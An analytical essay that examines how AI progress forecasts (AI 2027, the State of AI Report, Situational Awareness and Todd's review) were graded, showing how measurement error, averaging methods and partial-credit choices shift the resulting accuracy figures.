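
At the end of 2025, nine months after publication, a factor-3 error could make compute that was growing on schedule look as if it had stopped growing or doubled its pace. By the end of 2026, the same error would still move the pace multiplier by 0.42. If the starting value had the same error, the two would cancel, as with any growth rate. Scenarios with faster growth are also less sensitive to the error. At 10-fold a year, a factor of 3 is less than six months of growth.

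These figures show why the AI Futures Project was so unsure about the largest training run. Its best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it reported "extremely wide uncertainty". Even the comparison with Grok 4 depends on how GPT-4.5's compute is estimated. Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was eight times as large as GPT-4.5's using the estimate from benchmark scores, but only twice as large using the estimate from hardware.

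### The February 2026 result and its weights

The headline estimate was that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. This came from averaging within categories and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Taking the 15 predictions individually, without grouping them by category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and most of those were on schedule. If those seven averaged a pace of 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75. The AI Futures Project preferred the category average because it thought compute was less central to tracking AI progress than what AI can do with it. That reason is sensible, and publishing both results lets readers who disagree use the mean of all 15 predictions.

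Errors in the outcomes matter less than this choice. Changing the pace of the largest run from 0 to 1 would raise the mean of 15 predictions by seven points, or the average of five equally weighted categories by about three. A shared error would have a larger effect. If growth in all seven compute records were understated by a factor of 1.3, correcting it would raise the mean from 75% to 86%. Raising the mean to 100% would require all seven to be understated by a factor of about 1.8, which is unlikely because they covered different quantities. The conclusion that progress was slower than AI 2027 predicted therefore holds under any plausible error in compute, but the 65% figure is much less certain.

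The exact percentage matters because the AI Futures Project used it to date its forecasts. In the scenario, AI advances from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The period would begin in May 2027 at 84% and in April 2028 at 58%, so the choice of average moves the start by 11 months. The AI Futures Project then moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

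### The August 2026 regrading

Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. But they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions from the list as out of date, and had split AI's effect on software research into separate estimates for public and internal models. They did not grade the compute budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company because they had too little data.

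Part of the rise was real. In the comments on an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, Lifland wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations were about on trend, up from a pace of 44%. The scenario had a leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026. A reader in the same discussion put OpenAI at $852 billion, while secondary markets, where investors trade existing shares, valued it slightly above $1 trillion. These figures leave it undecided whether the $1 trillion threshold was met, but they put the pace between about 80% and 100%, well above the earlier 44%. In a five-category average, that improvement alone would add four to six points to the headline figure.

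The effect of the new list is harder to determine because some exclusions raise the mean and others lower it. Removing the SWE-bench prediction, which had a pace of 0.19, would have raised February's mean from 75% to 79%. Also removing seven compute predictions with an average pace of 1 would have lowered it to 58%. The August list also included newer predictions. A clean comparison would score both lists at both dates and report all four results. Without it, the increase from 65% to 70–90% shouldn't count as a measured acceleration.

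Leaving out the Chinese company was reasonable for a central estimate, but a range would have been more informative, because dropping predictions that are hard to measure makes the total look more certain than the evidence allows. Lifland and colleagues had no good sense of how much compute China had, though the scenario's 12% share still seemed plausible to them. For such a prediction, a grader could assume a pace of 0.5 and then 1.5, and report both totals.

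They also call public salience their biggest predictive error, because the survey they had chosen showed no change. But they believed AI had become much more salient and wondered whether they should have picked another measure. A low grade here could be due to the survey question rather than the forecast.

### A starting value that moved

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research at AI companies, had the lowest pace multiplier in the February grading, at 17%. The essay in Second Thoughts took this to mean that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the figure was low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting value, uplift in early 2025. They lowered it partly in response to a METR experiment that found AI tools slowed programmers down.

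In a hypothetical example, the scenario had uplift rising from 1.30 to 1.60 and the current estimate is 1.35, so the pace is 0.05/0.30, or 17%. If uplift really started at 1.10, it has risen by 0.25, which is 83% of the predicted rise, so the scenario was wrong about the level but nearly right about the rate of growth. The AI Futures Project (2026) thinks its method arguably grades the scenario too harshly in this case, which is correct if the grade is meant to measure pace. A grader who wants to know whether the scenario described the world accurately should still count the wrong level against it. Reporting the errors in level and pace separately avoids having to choose between these two ways of grading.

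Nobody observes uplift directly, and Lifland called the estimate an educated guess. A later verdict still relies heavily on a similar quantity. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They derived this from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had reached about twice its historical rate, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

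The factor of 1.7 comes from applying the 80% on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 = 1.74. The ends of METR's range then become 1.2 and 2.4. If reality is five months ahead, the scenario reached 1.7 in about April 2027. If the scenario's acceleration above the normal rate was doubling every five months, its factor would have been about 1.35 in November 2026. The low end of METR's range would then put reality three months behind the scenario, and the high end ten months ahead.

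Under range grading, this verdict is undecided, although 1.7 remains the best single estimate. This matters considerably because the METR report was the biggest reason that all the forecasters involved moved their expected date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

### Partial credit in the State of AI Report

Most of the doubtful verdicts in the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, come from judgement rather than measurement. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if partials get no credit, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they get full credit.

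The choice affects the trend as well as the level.

| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

Whether the forecasters got worse depends on how much credit a "partially correct" verdict receives. These partial verdicts made up 14% of all verdicts before the 2025 set, but five of the ten in that set. If the underlying rate had stayed at 14%, five or more partials out of ten would occur less than 1% of the time. Either the newer predictions were harder to classify or the graders became more willing to give partials.

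A partial grade can mean that the predicted event happened, but at a different size or through a different company. It can also mean that a threshold was "approached but not crossed", in which case half credit makes sense only if the recorded value is uncertain. If the prediction is "at least 10^27 FLOP" and the recorded value is 8 × 10^26 with a factor-3 error, the prediction has a 37% chance of being true, so half credit is close to the right score. But if the recorded value is 1.25 × 10^27, equally far above the threshold, the prediction has a 37% chance of being false and still earns full credit. For a company's market value, which anyone can look up, a near miss should count as a miss. Unless the writers fix in advance how close counts as "approached", they also choose the width of the tolerance after seeing the result.

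The writers publish a reason for every verdict, never edit a prediction's wording, and advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion. These are good safeguards against self-serving grades. Having an outsider grade the 13 partials without seeing the original verdicts would be a stronger check, although self-graders aren't always lenient, as the uplift multiplier shows.

Measurement error could change a few grades. In 2023, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, and it graded this a miss a year later. Outsiders have to estimate such costs, so that grade is less certain than one for a completed acquisition. Changing it to a hit would raise the strict rate only from 48% to 49%. Two such changes would take the rate past 50%, but as the report points out, a coin flip is the wrong benchmark for predictions of unusual events. The report gives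 no probabilities for its predictions, so nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is better or worse than the forecasters expected.

Comparisons between topics are also weak because the samples are small. With half credit, the ten earlier predictions about industry scored 75% and the eight about hardware scored 44%. The gap of 31 points is only about 1.4 standard errors.

### Compute in Situational Awareness

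Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast that training compute for the leading models would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year until 2027. Applying that rate to GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 gives a value for every later date. Compute grows by an order of magnitude every 24 months at that rate, so it is easy to convert a gap between a model's compute and the trend into time.

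| Model | Released | Trend (FLOP) | Record (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, from benchmark scores | February 2025 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 12 months behind |
| GPT-4.5, from hardware | February 2025 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3 months ahead |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9 months ahead |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6 months behind |
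| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 months ahead |

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI was either a year behind the trend or slightly ahead of it, depending on how the model's compute is estimated. Epoch AI's Confident label allows an error of half an order of magnitude, which shifts a result by 12 months in either direction, so Grok 3 and Grok 4 are undecided too. Only Claude Opus 4 gets the same verdict at both ends of Epoch AI's range, which puts it 3 to 17 months behind the trend. But it is one company's smaller model, so it is weak evidence about a forecast for the frontier.

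The growth rate is also uncertain. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, recorded compute grew 4.9-fold a year, faster than the 3.2-fold in the forecast. If each record has an independent error of 0.30 orders of magnitude, the 90% interval runs from about 2.1-fold to 11-fold. Choosing Grok 3 because it had the largest recorded compute also biases the estimate upward. "Roughly on track" fairly describes the central figures, but the data are almost as consistent with growth well below the forecast. Over the full four years to 2027, the same errors would have half the effect on the estimated annual growth rate.

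Aschenbrenner expected algorithmic efficiency to add another half an order of magnitude a year. That rate is within Ho and colleagues' interval and above Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, but both studies stop at 2023, so neither covers the years he was forecasting.

### Todd's review of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with exceptional records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Dividing each miss by the error needed to reverse it shows which results are secure.

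Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. That 62-point miss is far too large to be explained by a discrepancy like the six-point gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% a year earlier.

Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but METR recorded a horizon of that length in April. Time horizons were doubling about every three and a half months, which leaves time for 2.3 more doublings in the eight months to December. The April figure would have to be almost five times too high for those forecasters to have been right. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends only a factor of 2.7 below the estimate, though that interval is for the 50% horizon.

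The revenue forecast was clearly too low, even though the margin looks small. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. If revenue was growing fourfold a year, a 10% overestimate of revenue would have shifted the date the companies passed $90 billion by less than a month.

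Measurement error could overturn only the forecast for work. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the recorded share was 5.7%. An error of 1.7 percentage points would erase the difference, and a survey's definition of assistance or choice of respondents could easily produce an error that large.

Todd also describes AI 2027 as one of the most accurate forecasts, citing the August pace of 70–90%. That judgement depends on which predictions belong in the average, which is uncertain. Revenue gives it independent support in one respect, since the scenario had the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026 and Anthropic was at about $65 billion. The scenario was too slow on revenue, so a single multiplier below 1 hides errors in both directions.

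The largest surprise was in mathematics, where grading the forecast depends on checking a proof rather than a measurement. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, Todd's forecast of a 7% chance by December 2027 has a Brier score of 0.86.

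However, the misses are not independent evidence. Todd attributes many of them to one mistake. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have forecast too low on every benchmark. Reviewing more benchmarks would show the size of that mistake more clearly, but would reveal little about how often such forecasters misjudge a trend.
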